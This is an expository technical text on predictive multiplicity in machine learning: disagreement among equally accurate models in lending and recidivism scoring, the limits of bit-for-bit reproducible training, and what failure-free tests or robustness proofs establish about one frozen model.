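Suppose a lender has five models and ten applicants. In the table, 1 means that the applicant would repay or that the model approves the loan.

| Applicant | Would repay | A | B | C | D | E | Conflict ratio | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
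| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the five models makes three mistakes on the ten applicants, so all are 70 percent accurate. If A is the reference, at least one other model disagrees with it on each of applicants 5 to 9, so the ambiguity is 50 percent. Half of the applicants therefore have a result that depends on which model the lender chose. But switching from A to any one other model would change at most two decisions, so the discrepancy is only 20 percent. Discrepancy also depends on the reference, and would be 40 percent for either B or E, because those two models disagree on four applicants.

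A decision with a low conflict ratio can still be wrong. All five models reject applicant 10, who would have repaid, and only model E classifies applicant 9 correctly.

These measures count yes and no answers, so with a cut-off of 0.5 they treat scores of 0.49 and 0.51 as a full conflict. Rashomon capacity, which Hsu and Calmon (2022) introduced, uses the probabilities instead. If model k assigns probabilities p_k to the possible answers, and p̄ is the average of these with weights w_k, then

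capacity(x) = maximum over weights of [sum over k of w_k · KL(p_k, p̄)]

where KL is the measure of difference used earlier to compare language models, here with base-2 logarithms. The usual way to report it is as 2 to the power of the capacity, which runs from 1, for identical probabilities, up to the number of possible answers. Two models with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 give 1.0002, while scores of 0.1 and 0.9 give 1.44.

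### Finding the competing models

Marx and colleagues calculate ambiguity and discrepancy exactly for linear classifiers, using a solver that searches all of them. For discrepancy, the solver finds the classifier whose predictions differ from the reference's most often while its error stays within the tolerance. For ambiguity, it finds the most accurate classifier that reverses each person's prediction, and counts the person as affected if that classifier's error is within the tolerance. If the solver runs out of time, it still gives upper and lower limits.

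The TreeFarms algorithm can list every near-optimal decision tree if the trees are small. For other kinds of model, developers have to retrain many times and keep the models that score well. Adding models to this collection cannot lower ambiguity, so an incomplete collection can only underestimate it. Marx and colleagues measured an ambiguity of 10 percent across 1,100 retrained COMPAS classifiers, whereas the exact search found 44 percent.

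Retraining comes closer to the full set if the training data vary too. Frohnapfel and colleagues created a dataset with random labels on half of the points, so good models should split evenly on that half. They trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 points with varying settings and seeds, but the trees agreed too often on the random half, presumably because they had all learned from the same random labels. Another 200 trees, each trained on a separate random sample of 800 of those points, came much closer to an even split. On COMPAS data, 500 retrained trees gave an ambiguity of 48 percent, compared with 52 percent for the more than two million trees that TreeFarms listed.

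The experiment with random labels included any model within ten percentage points of the best, a far looser standard than the one point that Marx and colleagues used. Retraining can also overstate some measures. On two of three datasets, it produced a higher count of people with a high conflict ratio than the full list of trees did, because retraining yields some trees more often than others, while the full list includes each tree once.

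### Scores for the risk of reoffending

Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 4 to 53 percent on eight US criminal justice datasets, at a tolerance of one percentage point. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, 72.9 percent of African-Americans had conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2 percent of white people. These figures include conflicts with classifiers that ordinary training might never produce.

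Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They built new models from about 17,500 releases. Each model adds up whole-number points for features of a person's history, and a worse record can never lower the score. They then searched for models within 1 percent of the best that also had similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

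The search produced 78 models. Two of them drawn at random agreed on 91 percent of the people in the test, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent. The models differed considerably in the points they gave to each feature, yet often made the same decisions. They disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

This agreement is well above the minimum that Singh and Castillo derive from error rates. Agreement is lowest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the cases. The five loan models average 1.5 errors per applicant, so the most even spread is one error on half the applicants and two on the rest. That would give an average self-consistency of 0.5, but the actual average is 0.76 because the models share some errors. For 78 models that are each wrong a third of the time, the minimum self-consistency is 0.55.

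Singh and Castillo conclude that many good models can exist without much conflict between their predictions. But the contrast with COMPAS is smaller than it looks, because the 91 percent figure is an average over pairs of models. At least two models disagreed about roughly 30 percent of people in Catalonia, compared with 44 percent in the COMPAS data. The Catalan search covered only part of the near-optimal set, so the full share there may be higher.

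To settle the conflicts, they propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. The table shows the results for people released in 2019.

| | Accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as currently used | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| One new scoring model (average of ten) | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
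| Lowest of the 78 scores | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Among the 1,881 people in this test, the lowest-score policy would wrongly flag about 200 fewer people than a single new model but miss nearly 80 more who went on to reoffend. Lowering scores improves accuracy here partly because only 29 percent of the test group reoffended and the training data left out everyone released between 2015 and 2018 who had not reoffended. The policy might do worse elsewhere.

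### Forecasts that move in opposite directions

Disagreement between models is harder to see when they predict a sequence of values. If one model forecasts 10, 11, 12 and another forecasts 12, 11, 10, their forecasts are never more than two units apart, but one predicts a rise and the other a fall. In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained 19 kinds of neural network on 11 datasets and kept all models with a validation error within 5 percent of the best. At a typical starting point, the forecasts of the two most divergent models moved in opposite directions on 84 percent of the steps.

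That figure is for the most extreme pair in a large and varied collection of models. On a typical step, about 20 percent of the models disagreed with the majority, with averages ranging from 8 percent for US economic indicators to 41 percent for exchange rates. The size of the gap between two forecasts was only weakly correlated with whether they moved in the same direction, with an average correlation of at most 0.26.

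In one example, 75 of 173 models predicted that the price of Bitcoin would rise over the following week and 98 predicted that it would fall. Perhaps no model can do much better on Bitcoin, but models also disagreed about electricity demand, which is more regular. In a forecast for Queensland, 165 models predicted that demand would peak the same evening and 167 predicted that it would peak the following morning. A grid operator would have to prepare differently for each.

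### Sending contested cases to a person

An organisation can also use disagreement to decide which cases need human review, much as an ensemble can abstain when its members disagree. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, give each case the score

consistency = |average probability − 0.5| − average change in the models' outputs under small changes to the input

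If the average probability is 0.8 and small changes shift the outputs by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Cases that score below a threshold go to a reviewer.

Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT repeatedly to recognise paraphrases and kept 100 models within three percentage points of the best. With a single model, about 40 percent of the wrong answers scored high enough to escape review. Averaging three models reduced this to 25 percent, and averaging all 100 to 15 percent. Averaging ten models gave nearly the same result as averaging 100, partly because the smaller groups were drawn from the same 100 models.

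Reviewing cases takes people's time. The researchers chose a threshold that let the share of cases under review exceed the error rate by up to 15 percentage points, and they assumed that reviewers are always right. Errors remain where the models are all wrong with high confidence, as they are about applicant 10.

### Accuracy for specific persons under the EU AI Act

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that European law already calls for information about individual cases. The EU AI Act places special duties on high-risk systems, including many used in employment, education and essential services. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy but does not define that level. Article 11, together with Annex IV, requires technical documentation to cover the degrees of accuracy for "specific persons". Article 13 requires the companies that develop a system (providers)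 to tell the organisations using it, "when appropriate", how it performs for specific persons.

Frohnapfel and colleagues infer from these provisions that average accuracy on a dataset is not enough. They suggest that the provider supply a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for any new person, since it cannot know in advance whom its customers will assess. Customers could then send cases with a high ratio to human review. Frohnapfel and colleagues present this as one possible way to comply, and acknowledge that the recommendation to customers goes beyond what the Act requires of them.

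The argument depends heavily on the words "specific persons". In both provisions these words are followed by "or groups of persons", so a provider could reply that separate accuracy figures for groups such as women or older applicants are sufficient. The conflict ratio also measures reliability rather than accuracy, since it is zero for applicant 10. It is practical, though, because a provider can calculate it before anyone knows the outcome.

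Technical standards will largely determine how providers must measure performance, and these standards were late. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start for most high-risk duties and August 2027 for others. The European Commission then proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, which legislators were still considering when Frohnapfel and colleagues wrote. The original dates may therefore no longer apply.

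### Arbitrary treatment or freedom to choose

One argument for treating multiplicity as a defect is that a rejected applicant could point to an equally accurate model that would have approved them, and the lender could not defend its own model on grounds of accuracy. In practice, applicants can rarely make this challenge because, as Singh and Castillo point out, affected people lack the information they would need to contest a score.

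Other researchers, including Semenova, Rudin and Parr, see multiplicity as a chance to choose a simpler or fairer model without giving up accuracy. The Catalan study supports the claim about simplicity. Its scoring models had a balanced accuracy of 70.0 percent, compared with 70.7 percent for CatBoost, a much more complex method that an outside audit had recommended. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for reoffenders and non-reoffenders.

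The study's evidence on fairness is weaker. On the training data, the largest gap between groups in the rate at which people were wrongly flagged was 30 points for the ordinary scoring models and 14 points for the lowest-score policy. But in the test year the gaps were only 2.5 and 0.5 points, which left little room for improvement.

Choosing a fairer model does not remove the arbitrariness either. Marx and colleagues searched the COMPAS models within the one-point tolerance for those with the smallest difference in accuracy between African-Americans and other groups. They found 102 models within 1 percent of the best on that criterion too. They support using a second criterion when it reflects a real goal, but not merely to break ties. They suggest that developers consider giving people with conflicting predictions the favourable result, or not deploying a model at all.

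The freedom to choose among equally accurate models is a good reason to compare them before deployment, but it does not justify a decision that depends on a choice nobody made deliberately. Complete agreement can also be harmful, because relying on a single model can entrench its errors. If all lenders used the same model, they could all reject the same creditworthy people.

### Making the models agree

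Evidence can settle some conflicts between models. Suppose one model predicts an average repayment rate of 70 percent for a group of 100 applicants, and another predicts 40 percent. If 65 of them repay, the second model is clearly wrong about this group, even though the models are equally accurate overall. Roth and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a procedure for reconciling models, and Haghighat and colleagues adapted it for practical use.

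Their algorithm finds the two models that disagree most on validation data and selects the cases on which one gives clearly higher probabilities than the other. It shifts the predictions of the model with the larger error on those cases towards both the actual outcomes and the average of all the models. If the shift reduces the error, the algorithm keeps it and applies it to new cases on which the same two models disagree in the same direction; otherwise, it discards the shift. It then moves on to the next pair.

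Haghighat and colleagues tested this on four datasets with 25 models each. The share of cases on which two models' probabilities differed by more than 0.05 fell by 91 to 99.8 percent. Accuracy ranged from 0.7 percent lower to 2.6 percent higher than with averaging the models. Part of the agreement follows from the method itself, because the shifts move the models towards a common average.

Agreement between models does not correct mistakes they share. Haghighat and colleagues therefore added a second method that adjusts each model's predictions to match the outcomes of similar people. This brought predictions closer to those outcomes, but accuracy fell on all four datasets, by up to 2.3 percent. When they also applied the label correction mentioned in the theory section, they avoided most of that loss.

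Calibration, a more common adjustment, rescales a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, tested three calibration methods on nine credit-risk datasets. For people in the rarer outcome class, the average rate of disagreement with the best model fell from 13.8 percent to between 8.4 and 9.8 percent. But calibration increased disagreement on two small datasets, with 1,000 and 1,319 records, where the models were already well calibrated. Cavus attributes the increase to calibration fitting noise in the small samples it used.

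These methods need data with known outcomes, and they can only correct errors that show up across a group of similar cases. They cannot establish which model is right about one applicant. The result also depends on the models a developer starts with, so a different set of 25 models might produce a different answer for the same person.

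## Why bit-for-bit reproducible training does not solve the problem

With enough care, a developer can remove the randomness that makes training runs differ, so that a pipeline returns bit-for-bit identical weights every time. The runs then agree because they all produce the same model, but that model may still be a poor one.

### Where the variation comes from

Most of the randomness in training is deliberate. It includes the starting weights, the data order, dropout and often augmentation, which alters examples slightly, for instance by flipping a photograph. The software makes all these choices with a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed.

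The remaining source is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends at 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

Graphics processors (GPUs) split a sum among many parallel threads, and some GPU programs add each partial result as it arrives. The order of arrival varies from run to run even when the seed is fixed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, identifies this variation as a common reason training does not repeat exactly.

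No seed controls the order of arrival, so developers have to use deterministic kernels, which are GPU programs that always add in the same order. If the seed is also fixed, the same weights and examples give exactly the same update at every step, and the whole run repeats. Some sources of variation can be hard to find. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a study of language models, reports that repeated runs of a trained model differed even in the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The researchers traced the differences to a single routine in another library, and the outputs matched exactly once they disabled it.

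### Repeating a choice does not justify it

In the two-feature example, run B started at (−0.2, 0.6) and ended with an error of 0.9 at (1, 0). If a developer fixes the seed that produces this start, every run returns the same poor model. Run A's seed is just as reproducible and produces a much better model. Both models have perfect test scores, so a developer who fixes the seed chooses between them without any evidence about which weights are right.

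Treating the seed as part of the pipeline means the pipeline can return only one model, but it gives no reason to choose that seed over another. It can also hide the problem, because retraining a hundred times with the same seed shows no variation between runs even when the data don't determine the model's behaviour. Using a hundred different seeds would reveal that variation.

### One bit is enough

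Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured the effect of each source of randomness in training. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying one source at a time, with 100 runs for each condition. They then fixed every source and changed one randomly chosen weight in the first layer by the smallest amount its number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

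| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Average disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Low-level GPU operations | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The disagreement figures are more informative than the spread in accuracy, which may be mostly noise. With 10,000 test images, unrelated disagreements at this rate could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.23 points on their own. The models gave different answers to about a tenth of the images, and a one-bit change caused practically as much disagreement as new starting weights, data order and augmentation together.

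Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a small difference can grow. In one pair of runs that began one bit apart, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first pass over the data and by 10.42 after the third, before both runs settled at about 90 percent. Any single source of variation between runs can set off the same divergence, so the effects of several sources are not additive, and a developer who removes all but one source still has nearly all of the variation.

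Linear models do not behave this way. When Summers and Dinneen made one-bit changes to linear classifiers, every test prediction stayed the same, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to make training unstable. The two-feature model is also linear, and raising w1 by 0.00001 at the start changes each final weight by only half that amount. It is still underspecified, because starting points that are far apart lead to different models. Instability is a separate problem that makes underspecification harder to manage in deep networks, where even a negligible change can lead to a different model.

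The result held for a larger classifier on ImageNet, where two runs disagreed on 20.6 percent of images after a one-bit change and on 20.7 percent when everything varied. It was weaker on the easy task of reading handwritten digits, where the figures were 0.30 and 0.56 percent.

The effect of a tiny change depends on how long training lasts. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan multiplied one starting weight by 1.001. In short training runs, this caused disagreement on 7.0 to 7.5 percent of predictions, compared with about 8.5 percent for entirely new seeds. After 128 passes through the training data, that gap had almost disappeared. When training lasted one pass, varying only one of three sources of randomness gave 25 to 40 percent less variance in accuracy than varying all three, but after 64 passes the variance was about the same. Changing the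 numerical precision of just the first training step had an effect similar to changing a weight.

Studies of language and speech models also suggest that one source of randomness is enough to make trained models differ. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, averaged the outputs of several language models, which helps only if the models differ. Varying either the data order or the starting weights alone gave most of the benefit. When Ginjala and colleagues switched off dropout in their speech model, 78 percent of the seed-to-seed spread in their main measure of the gap between ethnic groups remained.

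It is less clear how late in training a small change still matters. Summers and Dinneen found nearly the full variation between runs even when the first 50 of 500 passes through the data were identical. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny changes reliably separate runs early in training but that the effect diminishes rapidly. The results may differ because Summers and Dinneen left the randomness on for the rest of training, which gave the runs many more opportunities to separate.

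### Randomness from software and hardware

Fixing only the seed may do very little to reduce disagreement between trained models. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fixed every seed but not the order in which the GPU added numbers. Pairs of ResNet-50 classifiers trained this way on ImageNet disagreed on 14.68 percent of test images on average. When they made the GPU deterministic and varied the seeds instead, the figure was 14.89 percent.

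Accuracy varied much more on single classes than overall. The standard deviation for the most variable class was 4 times the overall one on CIFAR-10 and 23 times on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. As with the skin images, much of this is due to the small number of images in each group. If errors were independent, the standard deviation would be about 3.2 times the overall one for a class with a tenth of the images and 10 times for a class with a hundredth. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore close to what chance would produce, and the CIFAR-100 result is only moderately surprising for the most variable of 100 classes.

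Google's TPU chips run operations in a fixed sequence, so repeated training runs with the same seed gave identical results. But TPUs still round numbers, so the order of the inputs can affect the result. Zhuang and colleagues put all 50,000 training images into a single batch and changed only their order within it. The order would make no difference in exact arithmetic, yet the resulting models made different predictions.

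Deterministic kernels can be slow. Across ten standard networks and three types of GPU, deterministic training took between 101 and 211 percent of the normal GPU time. The worst case was 746 percent, for a different network with large filters on the oldest GPU. The slowdown has since decreased. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, fixed the order of addition in 27 kernels and brought 19 of them within 10 percent of their unrestricted speed. *DeepSeek-V4* describes using deterministic kernels throughout training with minimal overhead. For running a finished model, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early method reduced throughput by about 61.5 percent and a later version by about 34 percent.

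### Recent measurements on language models

In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) copied a language model with 77 million parameters partway through pretraining, changed the copy's weights by a nominal 0.00001, and continued training both versions on the same text. When they made the change at step 2,000, the two models favoured different next tokens 35.7 percent of the time after 200 more steps, although their losses were nearly equal. On 200 commonsense questions, 28 answers changed while accuracy stayed at 56.0 percent. The same change at step 4,000 altered none of those answers.

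Each question had two options, so this model was barely better than guessing, and its answers were easy to flip. The effect was smaller in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where about 2.3 percent of the favoured tokens changed. But about a third of the texts it generated differed, because one changed token affects everything after it.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about underspecification in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, because they measured a behaviour that training did not reward. They used reinforcement learning to reward a 1.5-billion-parameter model for solving arithmetic puzzles, then measured how often it admitted that a failed attempt had failed.

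A GPU often processes a batch of examples in several portions and adds up the results. Feng and colleagues kept the seed and data fixed and changed only how they divided the batch, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic. Across six ways of dividing it, the resulting models reported between 18.6 and 84.8 percent of their failures. Repeating a run with the same division gave bit-for-bit identical results in all five attempts.

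Each of these six pipelines could therefore pass a reproducibility check. A developer who divides the batch to fit the GPU's memory may unknowingly change how often the model reports its failures. The six models solved between 32.7 and 46.3 percent of the puzzles, but how often they reported their failures varied far more.

A clear rule in the training data made behaviour consistent without a fixed seed. Feng and colleagues included the phrase "Thanks for the question" in some training examples without indicating when to use it. After reinforcement learning, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 90 percent across runs. When a marker in each prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 runs ended training following the rule perfectly.

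### When the data, library or hardware changes

Bit-for-bit reproducibility lasts only as long as the training environment stays the same. Yang and colleagues point out that PyTorch guarantees it only for one release on one platform. Even a driver update can change the rounding, because the driver sometimes generates the final machine code. Feng and colleagues found that switching to another Nvidia GPU could change a model's outputs from the first training step. Over a product's lifetime, a developer will probably have to correct some training data, install a security update or replace old hardware.

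After such a change, the same seed may no longer produce the same model. The experiments with tiny changes suggest that retraining a deep network would then be much like using a new seed, and would return a different model from the near-optimal set. In the two-feature example, a library update might make the same seed generate different random numbers, so that retraining returned run B's model instead of run A's. A developer who retrains a model after an assessor approves it therefore cannot rely on the seed to preserve its behaviour.

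How much the behaviour would change depends on the pipeline. The image experiments measured disagreement on ordinary test images, so they do not show how much two models that started one bit apart would differ under distribution shift.

### What deterministic training does provide

Deterministic training can link the evidence about a pipeline to the frozen model. If the record of the pipeline includes the seed and the software, it fits only one model, so an assessor can retrain from the record and check that every weight matches. If full retraining is too expensive, the assessor can repeat the training between two saved points. The saved files must then include the optimiser's memory of earlier updates as well as the weights, because Liu and colleagues found that small changes to either had similar effects.

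Reproducible training also helps engineers debug, because they can replay the exact step at which training went wrong. If two runs that should be identical differ, they know to look for a hardware or software fault. Summers and Dinneen could measure the effect of changing a single bit only because they held everything else fixed.

Zhuang and colleagues call deterministic tooling critical for AI safety in areas such as medicine and credit scoring. This is reasonable for audits, which need repeatable results. But they are also concerned that accuracy for underrepresented groups varies between runs. Determinism would not help a group that happened to get a bad model, because every rerun would produce the same model.

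Deterministic training makes tampering easier to detect. If someone altered the weights after training, or used data missing from the record, a rerun would almost certainly produce different weights. Without determinism, the weights would differ even if nobody had tampered, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering. Similar checks can work on a model in use. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that repeated runs gave identical outputs when the GPU type, software, numerical format and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. But a matching training rerun shows only that the developer followed the record, so it would not expose harmful examples in the recorded training data.

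## What a test or a proof about one frozen model establishes

An assessor who approves a frozen model approves one set of weights. Other seeds might have produced models that behave differently, but nobody will deploy those models, so the assessor doesn't need to consider them for inputs like those in the test.

### Passing a test without a failure

Suppose that a frozen model fails on a share q of the cases it receives in use. If the test draws n cases independently from the same distribution, the chance that the model passes all of them is (1 − q)^n. The 95 percent upper limit on q is the value that brings this chance down to 5 percent:

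(1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives q ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 cases without a failure, the limit is 0.03 percent. The calculation does not use the architecture, the training data or the seed, so the limit holds however the developers arrived at the model, provided that the test data played no part in choosing it. Most classifiers make some mistakes. The method still works for them, but the limit is higher, at about 4.7/n for one failure.

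Safety engineers use the same calculation for conventional software. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the number of failure-free demands needed to support a given claim. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 such demands at 95 percent confidence and 4,600 at 99 percent. Engineers put the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of this size (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016, *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*).

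The test cases must be independent, which is easy to get wrong with data such as video. If 10,000 frames come from 100 recordings, and the model gets each recording entirely right or entirely wrong, the test contains only 100 independent cases and the limit is 3 percent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a theorem that lets an assessor check how far doubts about independence weaken the claim. The testers must also notice every failure, which is fairly easy when a reactor fails to shut down as it should, but harder when a medical image's label may be wrong.

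### When the inputs in use differ from the test

The limit also depends on the mix of test cases. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. With the same weights, its accuracy would be about 94 percent on a test of 900 cats and 100 dogs, about 86 percent on a test of 100 cats and 900 dogs, and 90.7 percent at the actual ratio in Germany, which Wiesbrock puts at about four cats to three dogs.

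If no kind of input is more than r times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most r times the rate in the test (see the bound in the theory section). The limit of 3/n therefore becomes 3r/n. With 10,000 failure-free cases and r = 20, the limit rises from 0.03 to 0.6 percent.

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example of 3,000 failure-free tests divided among five classes of demand. The rarest class received six tests, or 0.2 percent. If that class makes up 10.2 percent of actual use, then r is 51 and the simple formula raises the limit on the failure rate from 0.1 to 5.1 percent. An exact calculation gives 4.0 percent, because six passes show only that the failure rate within that class is below about 39 percent, and 39 percent of 10.2 percent is 4.0 percent.

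A few well-placed tests remove most of this weakness. The table shows the limit when any one class may become ten percentage points more common than planned.

| Test plan | Total tests | Worst-case limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 3,000 | 4.0% |
| 300 more tests of the rarest class | 3,300 | 0.23% |
| 300 more tests of every class | 4,500 | 0.10% |

If the test contained no inputs of some kind, r is infinite and the test gives no upper bound on how often the model fails on them. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of critical software that stops performing its normal function when a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. The software could handle millions of demands without a failure if that combination never occurred, and still fail whenever it occurred in a new application. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore insist that past and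 future inputs have identical distributions. Bishop and Povyakalo show that this requirement is stricter than necessary when the two distributions overlap and an assessor knows roughly by how much.

That knowledge is hard to get for a neural network. The formula for classes assumes that the tests within each class resemble the cases in use, but a photograph from a new type of camera would belong to the class of retinal photographs even if it didn't resemble the ones tested. Pixelated images look familiar to a person, but if an ordinary test set contains none, as may happen, r is infinite for them too.

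*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes ordinary validation as a contract that covers only average performance on future data from the training distribution. Retraining with other seeds shows how much behavior can vary outside those terms. If someone had tested only one of McCoy and colleagues' 100 language models, and only on ordinary sentences, they would have had a sound estimate of its accuracy on such sentences. They would have had no idea how it handled sentences with subject and object swapped. The other 99 models do not affect what that model does, but they show that its ordinary score is compatible with very different results on swapped sentences. Testing the model directly on swapped sentences would show how it handles them, without any need for the other models.

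### Evidence borrowed from other models

Direct tests take a lot of resources, so assessors often rely partly on evidence about related models. Cross-validation is a common example. A developer splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains ten models on nine parts each, tests each model on the remaining part, and averages the results. The developer then usually trains a final model on all the data, so the deployed model is not one of the ten that were tested.

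Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that even in ordinary linear regression, an unusually good cross-validation result is no sign that the final model is better than the models other samples would have produced. The proof assumes that the noise follows a bell curve with constant variance. For any given set of inputs, the residuals, which are the gaps between the data and the fitted line, are then statistically independent of the fitted weights. The cross-validation result depends only on the residuals, while the final model's true error depends only on the weights. Cross-validation estimates the average error of the models that different samples would produce.

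Results from sibling models can still improve an estimate for the frozen one, as Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025) show in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*. One of their methods combines the frozen model's own test result with the average result of its siblings:

estimate = (own result/σ² + sibling average/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the frozen model's own test, and τ is the standard deviation of the siblings' true error rates. Suppose the frozen model has an error rate of 8 percent on a small test, with a standard error of 2 points, and its siblings average 5 percent. If τ is 1 point, the combined estimate of the frozen model's error rate is 5.6 percent. If τ is 10 points, the estimate is 7.9 percent, because the siblings' average then has almost no weight.

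The formula shows why underspecification weakens evidence borrowed from siblings. On ordinary data, τ is often small and the siblings are informative. Under distribution shift, τ can be many times larger, so an assessor has to rely on the frozen model's own results. Even in favourable conditions, borrowing may help only modestly. When Pan and colleagues predicted bicycle rentals from small samples, their methods reduced the average estimation error by about 5 percent in one of the better cases. Their siblings differed in training data rather than seed. Borrowing also assumes that the frozen model is typical of its siblings, which is false if someone chose it for its score.

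Regulators also accept comparisons with earlier systems. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, mention a US approval route for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and a French railway rule that a change must leave safety at least as good as before. They calculate what such a comparison supports. If the old system's failure probability is p, and the assessor is confident to degree c that the new system is no worse, the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as

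1 − c(1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and c = 0.9, the worst case is about 10 percent, because a system that turns out to be worse might fail every time. After 100 failure-free tests of the new system, the updating formula that Littlewood and colleagues use reduces the worst case to about 0.14 percent. Borrowed evidence is therefore valuable if the assessor can justify c = 0.9. For a retrained neural network, that value may be reasonable for accuracy on ordinary inputs, which hardly changes between seeds in many pipelines. It is much harder to justify for behaviour that the ordinary test does not measure.

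Even an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one cannot treat the two as the same. Littlewood and colleagues warn that starting from the old system's range of possible failure rates gives optimistic predictions. For example, suppose the old system was equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100 demands, and the new one is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 1,000. If both pass 1,000 tests, the old system is almost certainly perfect, because the tests would nearly always have revealed a fault that large. The new system could easily have passed with its smaller fault, so its expected failure rate after the tests is about 600 times that of the old one.

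Retraining a model after approval raises the same difficulty, because the 3/n limit applies only to the old weights. When a nuclear protection system fails a test, engineers correct the software and restart the tests from the beginning. As Wiesbrock points out, a developer cannot find and repair the faulty part of a neural network in this way. The developer usually has to retrain it, and the new model may fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. If the developer trained the new model on the failed test cases, or kept retraining until a model passed, the test also needs new cases.

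### Choosing the seed with the best score

The 3/n limit does not hold if a developer uses the test to choose the model. Suppose a developer trains 20 models, each of which fails on 0.03 percent of cases, and deploys one that passes all 10,000 test cases. Each model has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the models' results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. Passing the test is then weak evidence that the failure rate is below 0.03 percent.

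The developer can correct for this by dividing the 5 percent among the 20 candidates. The limit becomes ln(400)/n, or about 6/n, which is 0.06 percent for 10,000 cases. This limit holds even if the models share many failures. Testing the chosen model on 10,000 fresh cases would restore the original 0.03 percent. An assessor who receives only the winning model and its score cannot make the correction, because it depends on how many candidates the developer tested.

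Choosing the best seed helps only if the differences between seeds are real. The differences in accuracy between Jordan's fully trained image classifiers mostly were not. Differences between seeds in certified robustness do seem to be real.

### Proofs about one network

Certified robustness requires a separate proof for each image that no change of up to ε per pixel alters the network's answer. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs without sampling them, and it remains valid however networks trained from other seeds would behave. It does not show that the answer is correct, since a network may read a 3 as an 8 under every allowed change, and it does not cover larger changes or other images. The share of images with a proof is a sample statistic, so it can vary with the choice of images.

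The table gives this share for Le and Cao's digit and Mars networks at several values of ε, along with the correlation between the results on the two halves of the images.

| Task | ε | Average share proved | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.99 |
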